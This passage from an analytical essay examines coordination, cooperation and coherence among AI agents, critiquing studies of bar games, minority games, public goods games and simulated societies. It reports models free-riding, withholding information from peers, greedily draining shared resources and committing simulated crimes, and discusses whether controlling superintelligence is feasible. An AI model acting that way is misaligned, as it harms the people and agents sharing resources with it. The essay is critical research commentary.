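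Arthur simulated 100 people and gave each a different random set of simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each person followed whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating but averaged 60. At any time about 40 per cent of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and the rest predicted fewer, even though individuals kept changing rules. Regular cycles soon disappeared because people who noticed one acted on it. Arthur doubted that more intelligent forecasting methods would change the overall pattern.

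In laboratory market-entry games, people decide whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) cites experiments in which the number of entrants settled close to the efficient level, though the experimenters found it hard to predict any one player's choice.

### Memory and variety in the minority game

In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the bar problem into the minority game. An odd number of players repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Each player has a few fixed strategies, each of which is a table that gives a choice for every possible sequence of recent winning sides. With a memory of three rounds, the table has eight rows.

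Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, simulated 101 players who each had two random strategies and used whichever would have done better so far. If the players had chosen sides by tossing coins, the number on one side would typically have been about five away from half. With very short memories, that gap was much larger. It was smallest at a memory of six rounds, where it was below the coin-tossing level, and it slowly rose back toward that level with longer memories.

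The large swings happen because players learn the same lesson. Suppose the left side happens to win after a certain sequence of results. Every strategy that recommended "left" after that sequence gains a point. When the sequence next occurs, about three quarters of the players go left, because only a quarter hold two strategies that both recommend "right". The right side wins easily. A longer memory makes more strategies possible, so fewer players hold similar ones.

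Players with longer memories did better because memory length determined how varied the strategies were, not because they knew more about the past. In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, Cavagna gave all the players the same invented history in every round, and the swings were the same size as with the true history. When each player received a different invented history, the results matched coin-tossing. *Memory is relevant in the symmetric phase of the minority game* later found that the true history does make a difference when memory is very short for the number of players. *Dynamical Mechanisms in Multi-agent Systems* also found that diversity among players reduces the swings in the crowded phase, where memories are short, and has no effect outside it.

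Players can do much better than by tossing coins if they combine randomness with some information about the crowd. Suppose 61 of 101 players are on the left, ten more than the ideal 51. If all 61 reason that the left is too crowded and move, all 101 players end up on the right. If each moves with a probability of 10/61, about ten move, with a typical error of three. A second correction reduces the typical error to less than two. *Cooperation amongst competing agents in minority games* (2011) describes a strategy along these lines, in which the chance of switching depends on how far the group is from the optimum. Biswas, Ghosh and colleagues (2011), in *Continuous transition of social efficiencies in the stochastic strategy minority game*, showed that players need only a reasonably close guess at the excess.

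### How correlation causes overload

Suppose $N$ agents share a resource that can serve $C$ of them at a time. If each independently uses it with probability $C/N$, average demand equals capacity. With three agents and a capacity of one, each goes with probability 1/3. Nobody goes in 8 rounds out of 27, exactly one agent goes in 12, and two or three go in the remaining 7. The resource is therefore overloaded in

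$$1-\left(\tfrac23\right)^3-3\cdot\tfrac13\left(\tfrac23\right)^2=\tfrac{7}{27}\approx25.9\%$$

of rounds, and idle in slightly more.

If the agents reason alike, their choices are no longer independent. Let $A$ be the number who go, $p$ the probability that each goes, and $\rho$ the correlation between any two agents' choices. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(A)=Np(1-p)\,[\,1+(N-1)\rho\,]$$

If 100 people each decide independently to go to the bar with a probability of 0.6, attendance has a variance of 24 and typically differs from 60 by about five. A correlation of 0.1 between their choices multiplies the variance by 10.9 and raises the typical difference to 16. The effect grows with the number of agents, so a similarity too slight to notice between two agents can cause large swings in a city's use of a shared resource.

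Capable AI models make similar mistakes, though researchers disagree about how much of the similarity comes from capability. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found that more capable models traded more alike in a simulated market, even after accounting for their common response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. But adding AI traders brought prices closer to true value, unless all of them received the same false commentary. Acting alike is useful when the same choice is right for everyone, but no choice at the bar is right for everyone.

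### Larger models in the bar game

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran 43 experiments in which three or four agents played the bar game for 30 to 100 rounds. The bar had room for one or two. Most of the agents were language models, which knew the capacity, the number of players and recent attendance, but could not communicate. With four agents and a capacity of two, a group of larger models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the bar in 72.5 per cent of rounds. Smaller models from the same three companies did so in 53.8 per cent. Agents who each went with probability 1/2 would overload it in 31.25 per cent.

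Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their comparison between larger and smaller models is not fully controlled. Their experiments also varied the "personality" in the instructions and the way randomness entered the choices, and they report no significance test for the difference between model sizes. When three large models shared a bar with room for one, cautious agents overloaded it in 25 per cent of rounds and optimistic agents in 89 per cent, so an unequal mix of personalities could explain the whole difference between model sizes.

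The paper attributes the overloads to correlated reasoning, but correlation alone can't produce an overload rate of 72.5 per cent. An overload takes at least three of the four agents, so average demand must have been at least $0.725\times3\approx2.2$, which is above the capacity of two. The larger models therefore went too often on average, whether or not they went at the same times.

The scoring gave agents a reason to overload the bar. An agent won a point by going when the bar had room or by staying at home when it was overcrowded, and lost a point otherwise. The instructions were to maximise their own score, not to prevent overloads. If four independent players go with the same probability and none can gain by changing it, each goes about 65 per cent of the time, and they overload the bar in about 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models came close to this figure. The coin that Mori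 and Johnson use for comparison is meant instead to match average demand to capacity.

Some of the paper's figures also conflict. It sorts agents by their behaviour and puts 19 of the 20 large-model agents that played in groups of four into an "aggressive" category. The 42 agents in that category took part in an overload in 21 per cent of rounds on average. But if the bar was overloaded in 72.5 per cent of rounds, the 20 large-model agents took part in an overload in at least 54 per cent on average. The 19 in the category would then raise its average above 21 per cent even if the other 23 members never took part in an overload, so the figures can't all describe the same runs. The paper calls these statistical categories "tribes", but the agents had no means of forming groups.

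### Five levels of sophistication

In Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, seven agents use very small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters. The models do not reason about the game. A program gives each one a list of digits showing recent demand, and the model assigns probabilities to the next digit. The program adds up the probabilities for demand at or below capacity to get $p_{\text{LLM}}$. The agent then goes with probability

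$$p_{\text{eff}}=d\,p_{\text{LLM}}+(1-d)(1-p_{\text{LLM}})$$

where $d$ is its disposition. An agent with $d=1$ follows the forecast, and one with $d=0$ does the opposite.

| Level | Models | Learning | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None: a coin weighted to $C/N$ | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

Agents learn by adjusting their dispositions after wins and losses. Extra code lets them form groups with others that have similar dispositions.

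When the resource could serve three agents or fewer, level 1 overloaded it least often and level 2 most often. When it could serve four or more, levels 4 and 5 did best, and at five or more they almost never overloaded it. Johnson concludes that sophistication is harmful when capacity is below about half the number of agents and helpful when it is above that.

The level 5 agents usually formed two groups of three, with one agent left over. If the members of each group act together, and each group independently has an even chance of going, the variance of demand is a quarter of the sum of the squared group sizes. That sum is $3^2+3^2+1^2=19$ for these groups, compared with $7^2=49$ for a single herd and 7 for seven independent agents. Demand therefore varies less with these groups than with a single herd, but more than with independent agents. The two large groups also tended to oppose each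 other. If one goes whenever the other stays, demand is always three or four, so it never exceeds a capacity of four or more. In a larger test with 15 agents, grouping reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of six but increased them by 8.9 points at a capacity of ten.

The crossover near half capacity has a simpler explanation. At levels 4 and 5, the dispositions start evenly spread between 0 and 1. If all the models made the same forecast, the average agent would therefore begin with an even chance of going, whatever the forecast and the capacity. The table compares seven agents who each go independently with probability $1/2$ to seven who each go independently with probability $C/N$.

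| Capacity | Overload with weighted coins | Overload with fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Fair coins do worse than level 5 up to a capacity of three and better from four upwards, the crossover Johnson found. At a capacity of one, level 5 overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds, close to the 94 per cent for fair coins. Above half capacity, few overloads can simply mean the agents leave room unused. Johnson notes that average demand at level 5 stayed around three or four even when there was room for more.

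These levels vary diversity, learning and grouping, but not intelligence in the sense of achieving goals across many environments. Level 1, which performs best when the resource is scarce, contains no language model. Its designer knows the capacity and the number of agents, and sets the coin's odds to match. The agents never learn the capacity. Johnson, who co-founded a consultancy on AI deployment, advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging points to run identical cheap software in the cars. That advice depends on the coin's odds being set correctly. If the designer expected five working charging points and only two worked, the cars would overload them 98 per cent of the time.

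The paper also reports that some agents did very well while the system failed. At a capacity of one, the level 5 agents that followed their forecasts won 84 per cent of rounds. But agents also win by staying away from an overloaded resource, and most of those wins must have come that way.

### Copies of a stronger model

A better test of capability changes only the model. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) did this in an 11-player minority game, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All players received the same instructions and won or lost a point each round.

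A single Pro agent scored 0.11 more points a round than the ten Flash-Lite agents, a difference smaller than its standard error. With two or three Pro agents, the advantage disappeared. Six Pro agents scored 0.33 fewer points a round than the five Flash-Lite agents. A group of only Pro agents lost an average of 0.40 points a round, compared with 0.26 for a group of Flash-Lite agents and about 0.25 for fair coins.

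Chong and colleagues attribute the losses to players sharing a model, because six players who choose alike form the majority whichever side they pick. The correlation between Pro agents' choices was about 0.25 in that group, while Flash-Lite agents' choices were almost uncorrelated, so the stronger model was the more predictable of the two. This was a small pilot with at most three runs of each arrangement, and two models are too few to establish whether greater capability usually makes agents more predictable.

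The team also gave every agent a private random number, which it could have used to randomise its choice. This reduced the correlation in two of the three arrangements where they measured it, but did not restore the stronger model's advantage. Flash-Lite agents mentioned the number in 88 per cent of their explanations, but their choices matched the most obvious way of using it only 52 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

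Other experiments confirm that copies of a model have trouble choosing differently. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When the goal was to give the same answer as a partner, two copies of a model succeeded 72 per cent of the time and two people 31 per cent. When the goal was to give a different answer, the copies matched 27 per cent of the time and the people 4 per cent, although the models often explained correctly that they should pick something obscure. They matched less often when the team paired different models, gave them different personas, or told them to list many answers and pick one at random.

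Greater capability doesn't always make this worse. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues tested 13 models against copies of themselves in single-round games. In two-player games that reward choosing different actions, several small models did badly, while two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better. Among the smaller models, size did not predict success. Two copies that have identical information and choose independently between two options can differ at most half the time on average. The frontier models may have exceeded this by basing their choices on whether they were Player 1 or Player 2. Such labels don't always help. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), pairs of identical agents competed for targets and had to choose different ones. With randomness switched off, they never completed the task, even when one was assigned to lead and the other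 to follow.

### Talking, paying and booking

Without communication, labels or a shared history, even a superintelligence would face a limit in this game. If three identical agents share a resource with room for one, their best strategy in a single round is for each to use it with probability 1/3, and exactly one agent then uses it in only 12 cases out of 27. Greater intelligence can't raise that figure, but taking turns can, because the resource is then never overloaded or idle.

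In a repeated game, the agents could create the rota themselves. They go at random until a round in which exactly one goes, which takes 2.25 rounds on average. That agent knows it went alone, and the other two know that one other agent did. Those two then toss coins until exactly one of them goes, which takes another two rounds on average. The three then have an order and can take turns. Reasoning alike would help here, because all three have to think of the same scheme. Under Mori and Johnson's scoring, no agent could gain by breaking the rota in any single round. Their agents saw the attendance after every round and had at least 30 rounds, so the frequent overloads suggest that the models were not intelligent enough to find such a scheme, or could not carry it out.

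Communication would make this easier. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) describes 20 agents that could talk to one another. According to Mori and Johnson, the agents formed social groups, and attendance settled slightly above the crowding threshold. The experiment did not systematically compare them with calculated benchmarks, such as agents that decide by coin flip, so it is unclear how much talking helped.

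Prices work by using differences between people. Suppose a quiet evening at the bar is worth 1 dollar to one of the 100 people in Santa Fe, 2 dollars to the next, and so on up to 100 dollars. If admission costs 42 dollars, the 59 people who value the evening at 42 dollars or more come, and the bar stays below 60 without anyone having to forecast the crowd. But if everyone valued the evening at 50 dollars, all 100 would pay the 42 dollars and come, so a fixed price can't separate identical agents.

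For a resource that can be divided, such as bandwidth, bids can replace a fixed price. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes the Kelly mechanism, in which each agent offers a payment and receives a proportional share of the resource. If three agents offer 1, 1 and 3 dollars for ten units, they receive two, two and six units. The shares always add up to the capacity, so the agents cannot overload the resource, however similar they are. Selfish bidding can still waste some of the resource's value, but in theory at least three quarters of the best possible efficiency remains.

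A booking system is simpler still, because it can stop accepting requests once the places are full. If a hundred identical agents each ask for one of 59 places, it can choose among them by lottery. It needs an up-to-date measurement of capacity and a way to turn away agents without a booking, but it doesn't need to predict what any agent will do.

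## Whether more intelligent agents cooperate

In the El Farol bar problem, agents hinder one another because they want the same thing. In a social dilemma, their interests conflict because each agent gains by defecting, but all lose if all defect. Agents need some intelligence to see that defecting benefits them, so one might expect more intelligent agents to defect more often.

### One round and many

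Suppose two boats fish the same bay, and each captain can fish lightly (cooperate) or heavily (defect). The table gives the points one captain earns in a season.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns a captain 5 points instead of 3 if the other captain cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. In a single season, a selfish captain who sees this will defect, whatever she expects the other to do. Two such captains earn 1 point each, while two who hadn't worked this out might have cooperated and earned 3 each. This result depends on selfishness as well as intelligence. A captain who cared equally about both boats would cooperate, since that raises their combined total from 5 to 6 if the other cooperates, and from 2 to 5 if the other defects.

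Now suppose that after each season there is a probability $\delta$ that the same two captains will meet again. Both follow a rule called grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. A captain who keeps cooperating expects $3/(1-\delta)$ points in total. One who defects now earns 5 this season and 1 in each later season. Cooperating is at least as good if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta\ge\frac{5-3}{5-1}=0.5$$

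If another season is likely enough, selfish captains who think ahead can therefore have reason to cooperate. But a captain who expects the other always to defect still does best by defecting. A known last season also undermines cooperation. If there are ten seasons, nobody can punish a defection in the tenth, so selfish captains defect then. That leaves no reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first.

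### People sorted by test scores

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos gave participants a reasoning test made up of visual patterns and put high and low scorers into separate groups. Each group played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game in the table above but with different points. When there was a 75 per cent chance of another round, high and low scorers cooperated about equally at first. Cooperation then rose until it was almost complete among the high scorers, and declined among the low scorers.

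The two kinds of group did not differ when the chance of another round was 50 per cent. Scores also mattered little in games where a player didn't have to give up an immediate gain for a later one. The high scorers therefore seem to have been better at seeing when cooperation would benefit them, rather than kinder in general. In a follow-up, mixed groups cooperated more on average than separated ones. The low scorers gained a lot from mixing, while the high scorers lost a little and became less forgiving.

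Cooperation may depend on social intelligence as well as reasoning. Social intelligence is roughly the ability to work out what other people think and feel. In *The importance of cognitive diversity for sustaining the commons* (2019), Jacopo Baggio and colleagues compared it with general intelligence in a game where 216 students harvested a shared resource. When the resource became more productive during the game, groups with higher general intelligence did better. When it became less productive, groups high in both abilities harvested more and were less likely to exhaust it.

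These experiments contradict the general claim that intelligence leads to conflict between people, at least when most participants are students and intelligence is approximated by a test score.

### Reasoning models that free-ride

Experiments with AI models provided evidence in the other direction. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which grew by 60 per cent and was then divided equally among its members. With all seven in one pool, a contributed token returned 1.6 tokens to the group but about 0.23 to the agent who gave it. Agents could choose a pool whose members could spend further tokens to reward or punish one another. The table counts agents who contributed five tokens or fewer as free-riders.

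| Model | Reasoning model | Average contribution | Free-riders | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

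People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average. The reasoning models contributed less than the other models, and o1-mini sometimes wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

However, the models differ in more than reasoning, so the fairest comparison is between the three effort settings of o3-mini. The average contribution rose with effort across those settings, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run, as does the one for o1-preview. The free-riding was not very shrewd either, since the o1-mini agents earned slightly less than the 40 tokens a round they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

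Among newer models, the gap between those that reason and those that don't has largely disappeared. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas. In single-round games the recent models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. Only the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points, which in a single prisoner's dilemma means defecting. The result shows that the models can follow the argument about the two captains, but it is little evidence of what they would do with other goals.

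### Cooperation in repeated games

Results from repeated games are more varied. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the captains' payoffs. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company developed a model explained more of the variation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50 to 1.5 per cent in OpenAI's smallest models and rose from 8 to 57 per cent in Google's Flash models. Among recent Claude models, the larger ones cooperated more.

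The two extremes are not strictly comparable, because Claude Opus 4.6 and eight other frontier models played only against scripted opponents, once in each pairing, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models.

GPT-5 Nano's constant defection was also a poor strategy against some opponents, even for a selfish player. One of the scripts was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against it, an agent that always defects earns $5+9=14$ points. One that always cooperates earns 30, and one that cooperates nine times and then defects earns 32. Gemini 3 Pro came closest to this last pattern, cooperating more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, which makes sense only if it was pursuing something besides its own points or didn't think about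 the ending.

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds against scripted partners. The newer reasoning models, such as GPT-5.2, based their choices mainly on the partner's play and reputation. In a control game where cooperating always gives the better result, they cooperated almost without exception, which older models had failed to do. More capable models therefore seem better at telling a dilemma from a game that only resembles one, though de Melo and colleagues note that the two generations also differ in training and size.

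### Contracts and mediators

A contract, like repetition, can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose the two captains agree that anyone who defects must give the other 3 points. A lone defector then keeps 2 of the 5 points, and the captain who cooperated gets 3. If both defect, the transfers cancel out. Each captain now gets 3 points by cooperating, whatever the other does, and at most 2 by defecting.

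A mediator can do much the same without payments. Each captain may let the mediator decide for them. The mediator announces in advance that it will cooperate for both captains if both delegate, and defect for a captain who delegates alone. If one captain delegates, the other earns 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing.

Tewolde and colleagues let the models write such contracts and plans, vote on them, and play under the winning proposal. They also tested repetition, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. In a further test, of reputation, partners changed each round but could see one another's record. In the table, 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which users switch to the models that earn more.

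| Added rule | Average result | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, each of these rules lets selfish players sustain full cooperation, but the models did far better with some than with others. GPT-4o, the most cooperative model without added rules, did worst with mediators and contracts, at 24 and 45 per cent. The two Gemini versions reached over 85 per cent with mediators. Better strategic reasoning thus led models to defect more without added rules but cooperate more under a good rule. One exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached only 56 per cent with contracts, where it was sometimes too generous to models that defected.

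### Groups of four and groups of 64

These games had few players. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) told three small models to be either selfish or public-spirited and had them write strategies in advance as computer programs. Then 512 simulated users played in groups of 4 or 64, and tended to copy the model and instructions of those who had earned more. The table shows how far the total payoff rose from its worst possible value towards its best.

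| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In the large groups, about 80% or more of users ended up with selfish agents. The payoffs of the public goods game partly explain this. Each contributed point doubles and is then shared equally, so the contributor gets back half a point in a group of four but only about 0.03 points in a group of 64. A cooperator in the larger group therefore loses nearly twice as much per point contributed. A small group may also consist entirely of cooperators by chance, earn more than other groups and attract imitators, which hardly ever happens in a group of 64.

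The experiment shows how group size and imitation affect cooperation. It did not compare more and less capable models, so it can't show that intelligence caused the collapse.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the goals and time horizons the agents were given. When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximise their profit in the current round only, bidding for a shared resource settled at the selfish equilibrium. In another version, they gave instructions covering ten rounds and explained that everyone would gain if all lowered their bids. For example, if two bidders both offer 0.1 instead of 0.5, each keeps the same share and its profit rises from 0.5 to 0.9. With these instructions, the agents moved close to the best joint result. But they were also told to signal, to match low bids and to punish high ones, so the experiment shows that the agents can carry out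 a cooperative strategy, not that they would think of one. *SODE* (2026) reports that emphasising the long term increased a reasoning model's cooperation and made it more stable.

How much an agent remembers can also affect whether it cooperates. In one test in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it could see one past round and 25 per cent when it could see 80. Gemma 3 12B almost always cooperated, however many rounds it could see. A longer record contains more old defections that could lead a model to stop cooperating, but evidently not every model responds this way.

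Some apparent selfishness may also be a failure to do the task. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed the dilemma in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* Ten copies of a model needed information from one another, lost nothing by sharing it, and were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent of the tasks possible with perfect play, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79 per cent.

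Across eight models, Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between general capability and performance. They conclude that capability does not predict cooperation, but with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. They also tried to separate unwillingness from incompetence by automating half of the exchange. When a program answered every request truthfully, o3 completed 95 per cent of the possible tasks. When a program made the requests and o3 only had to answer, the figure was 15 per cent, which suggests that o3 withheld information. The test is less convincing for o3-mini, which answered 95 per cent of requests in the ordinary game but completed only 17 per cent of the possible tasks when the requests were automated. It may have had trouble handling so many requests.

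### Emergence World

In May 2026 the start-up Emergence AI published simulations of five societies, which Angelo (2026) describes in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*. Each society had ten agents, more than 40 locations, scarce resources, and laws against theft, deception and destroying property. The agents could talk, vote and manage resources, and each simulation was meant to last 15 days.

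| Model in the world | Crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Ran for 15 days in disorder |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | Ended after seven days |

In the GPT-5-mini world, the agents neglected their own survival. In the Claude world, 98 per cent of votes were for the proposals. The fifth world, which mixed several models, had the most disagreement.

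Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* states that the company ran each configuration several times with a consistent general pattern, and that the published figures come from one representative run. Ten agents interacting for two weeks are one observation of a society, not ten, because one early theft can affect everything that follows. Even if five out of five runs were peaceful, the chance of disaster in the next could still be 45 per cent by the usual statistical standard.

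The Gemini world had nearly four times as many crimes as the Grok world, but it lasted nearly four times as long, so both had about 46 crimes a day. Near-unanimous votes may just mean that copies of one model give similar answers. Since the models came from different developers and nobody ranked them by intelligence, the simulations can't show whether more intelligent agents build better societies.

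### Competition and the institutions that restrain it

Some writers conclude more broadly from social dilemmas that competition can drive intelligent agents to outcomes none of them wants. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the essayist Scott Alexander imagines a thousand fish farms around a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they earn nothing. If all the farms use filters, which cost $300 a month each, every farm earns $700, but an owner who then switches off the filter earns $999.

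Every owner may understand this perfectly. Competition makes the problem worse, because owners who keep their filters have less money to expand and may lose their farms to those who don't. Willis and colleagues mention a similar case involving AI, in which programs competing to download training data from small code-hosting websites sent so many requests that some of the sites went down.

The reply is that intelligent agents can also see the trap and build institutions to avoid it. The owners could sign a contract that fines anyone without a filter. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and fisheries for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone from sending more cows to the common summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The experiments with contracts also support the reply, because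 competition between models made cooperation more common once a suitable rule was in force. But the reply depends on the premises that someone can enforce the agreement, that breaches can be detected, and that the parties have a shared interest in making it.

In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, a computer program carried out the contracts, so no agent could refuse to pay. Real enforcement takes resources and may fail. In the public goods game, given their contributions, the high-effort o3-mini agents would have earned about 47.5 tokens each per round without punishment. They earned 37, because each token spent on punishment also destroyed three of another agent's tokens.

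Enforcement is hardest against an agent with more power than the rest. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of a model share a resource that doubled after each harvest, up to a limit. When the four agents had equal power, GPT-4o, GPT-5, o3 and two other models sustained the resource for all 12 rounds in every run. When one agent, the "king", could move last and take everything left, GPT-4o still sustained it in every run, o3 in two of five, and GPT-5 in none.

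This greed also hurt the kings. Under Borah's rules, an agent earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what remained. Suppose the pool holds 120 units and the others take 45. A king who takes 15 earns 20 points and can repeat this every round, for a total of 240. A king who takes all 75 earns 25 points once, and the resource is gone. A more far-sighted king would have spared the resource out of self-interest, at least until the last round, but the others would still have depended on the king's judgement.

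As for detection, suppose a captain's defection comes to light only with probability $q$, and honest captains are never wrongly accused. The chance of another season must then be at least

$$\delta\ge\frac{1}{1+q}$$

for cooperation to pay. If every defection comes to light, this is the earlier threshold of 0.5. If half do, it rises to 0.67, and if one in ten does, to 0.91. Cows on a pasture are easy to count, but a secret computer program isn't. Yao and colleagues found that larger groups approached the best joint result when each agent could see the others' bids, but not when it could see only the total. Greater intelligence makes inspectors better at finding breaches and cheats better at hiding them, and nothing in these experiments shows which effect is larger.

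The third premise depends on how evenly power is divided. Suppose two agents dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting over it, whoever wins. If they are equally likely to win, each expects 40 from a fight, so both prefer an even split. If one is certain to win, it expects 90 and will leave the other at most 10. If the stronger agent would lose nothing by fighting, it has no reason to leave the other anything. Agents may also cooperate at someone else's expense. The bidders who learned to offer 0.1 instead of 0.5 cooperated with each other, and this cut the seller's revenue to a fifth.

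## Whether a more intelligent agent acts less coherently

The fifth premise of the argument against control is that agents act less coherently as they become more intelligent. A single agent can act incoherently when one of its decisions defeats another, as when someone sets an alarm for six and switches it off when it rings.

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the best-known version of this claim, the "hot mess" theory of intelligence, in 2023. He was responding to a common fear that a superintelligent AI with a slightly wrong goal would pursue it relentlessly and ruin humanity in the process. He observed that humans seem to be the most intelligent creatures on Earth, yet they change their aims and sabotage their own plans. He also argued that more intelligent systems are more complex, and that complex systems are harder to make serve a single goal. If he is right,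 a superintelligence would be less dangerous than many people fear, but probably also worse at running an economy than others hope.

### The survey

Sohl-Dickstein tested his idea with the help of 14 acquaintances who had all done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. According to *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), four people drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments, with 60 entries in all. Five people then ranked all the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis.

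One group ranked the entities by intelligence, meaning how capable each was, regardless of how well it used its abilities. Another group ranked them by coherence, using a question with three wordings: how well the entity's behaviour could be explained as the pursuit of a single fixed goal, how well its behaviour fit a self-consistent set of goals, and how far it was from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Within each category, the entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to be those that the second group ranked as less coherent. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence.

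These rankings are opinions, and they could show this pattern even if the hypothesis were false. A mussel opens to feed and closes when something touches it, so an observer can sum up its behaviour with one simple goal. A politician acts in far more kinds of situations, for reasons an observer may not know. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that people may mistake a plan they don't understand for incoherence.

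The way people choose examples can also create the pattern, especially for institutions. Suppose that half of companies are clever and the rest dull, that half are coherent and the rest messy, and that the two traits are unrelated. If dull, messy companies never become famous, every dull company on a list of famous ones is coherent, but only half of the clever ones are.

### Separating consistent from inconsistent errors

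Hägele's team, which includes Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with a measurement in a paper they published in January 2026 and revised in April. They put the same question to a model many times. The bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and the variance measures how widely the answers spread around their own average. For squared errors,

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

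The score for a set of questions is the total variance divided by the total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes cancel out on average.

Now imagine two models that each steer a ship to a harbour many times.

| | Average miss | Typical spread | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 km | 1 km | 100 | 1 | 1% |
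| Model B | 0.1 km | 0.3 km | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Model B typically ends up about 300 metres from the harbour, and model A about ten kilometres. A shipping company would choose model B, even though it scores as far less coherent.

The score can also rise just because a model improves. Suppose that a model repairs a piece of software and its repair passes a certain test with probability $p$. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. The error-incoherence is therefore

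$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p}=p$$

When a model's pass rate improves from 10 to 50 per cent, its score goes from 0.1 to 0.5. It looks less coherent because it used to fail more consistently.

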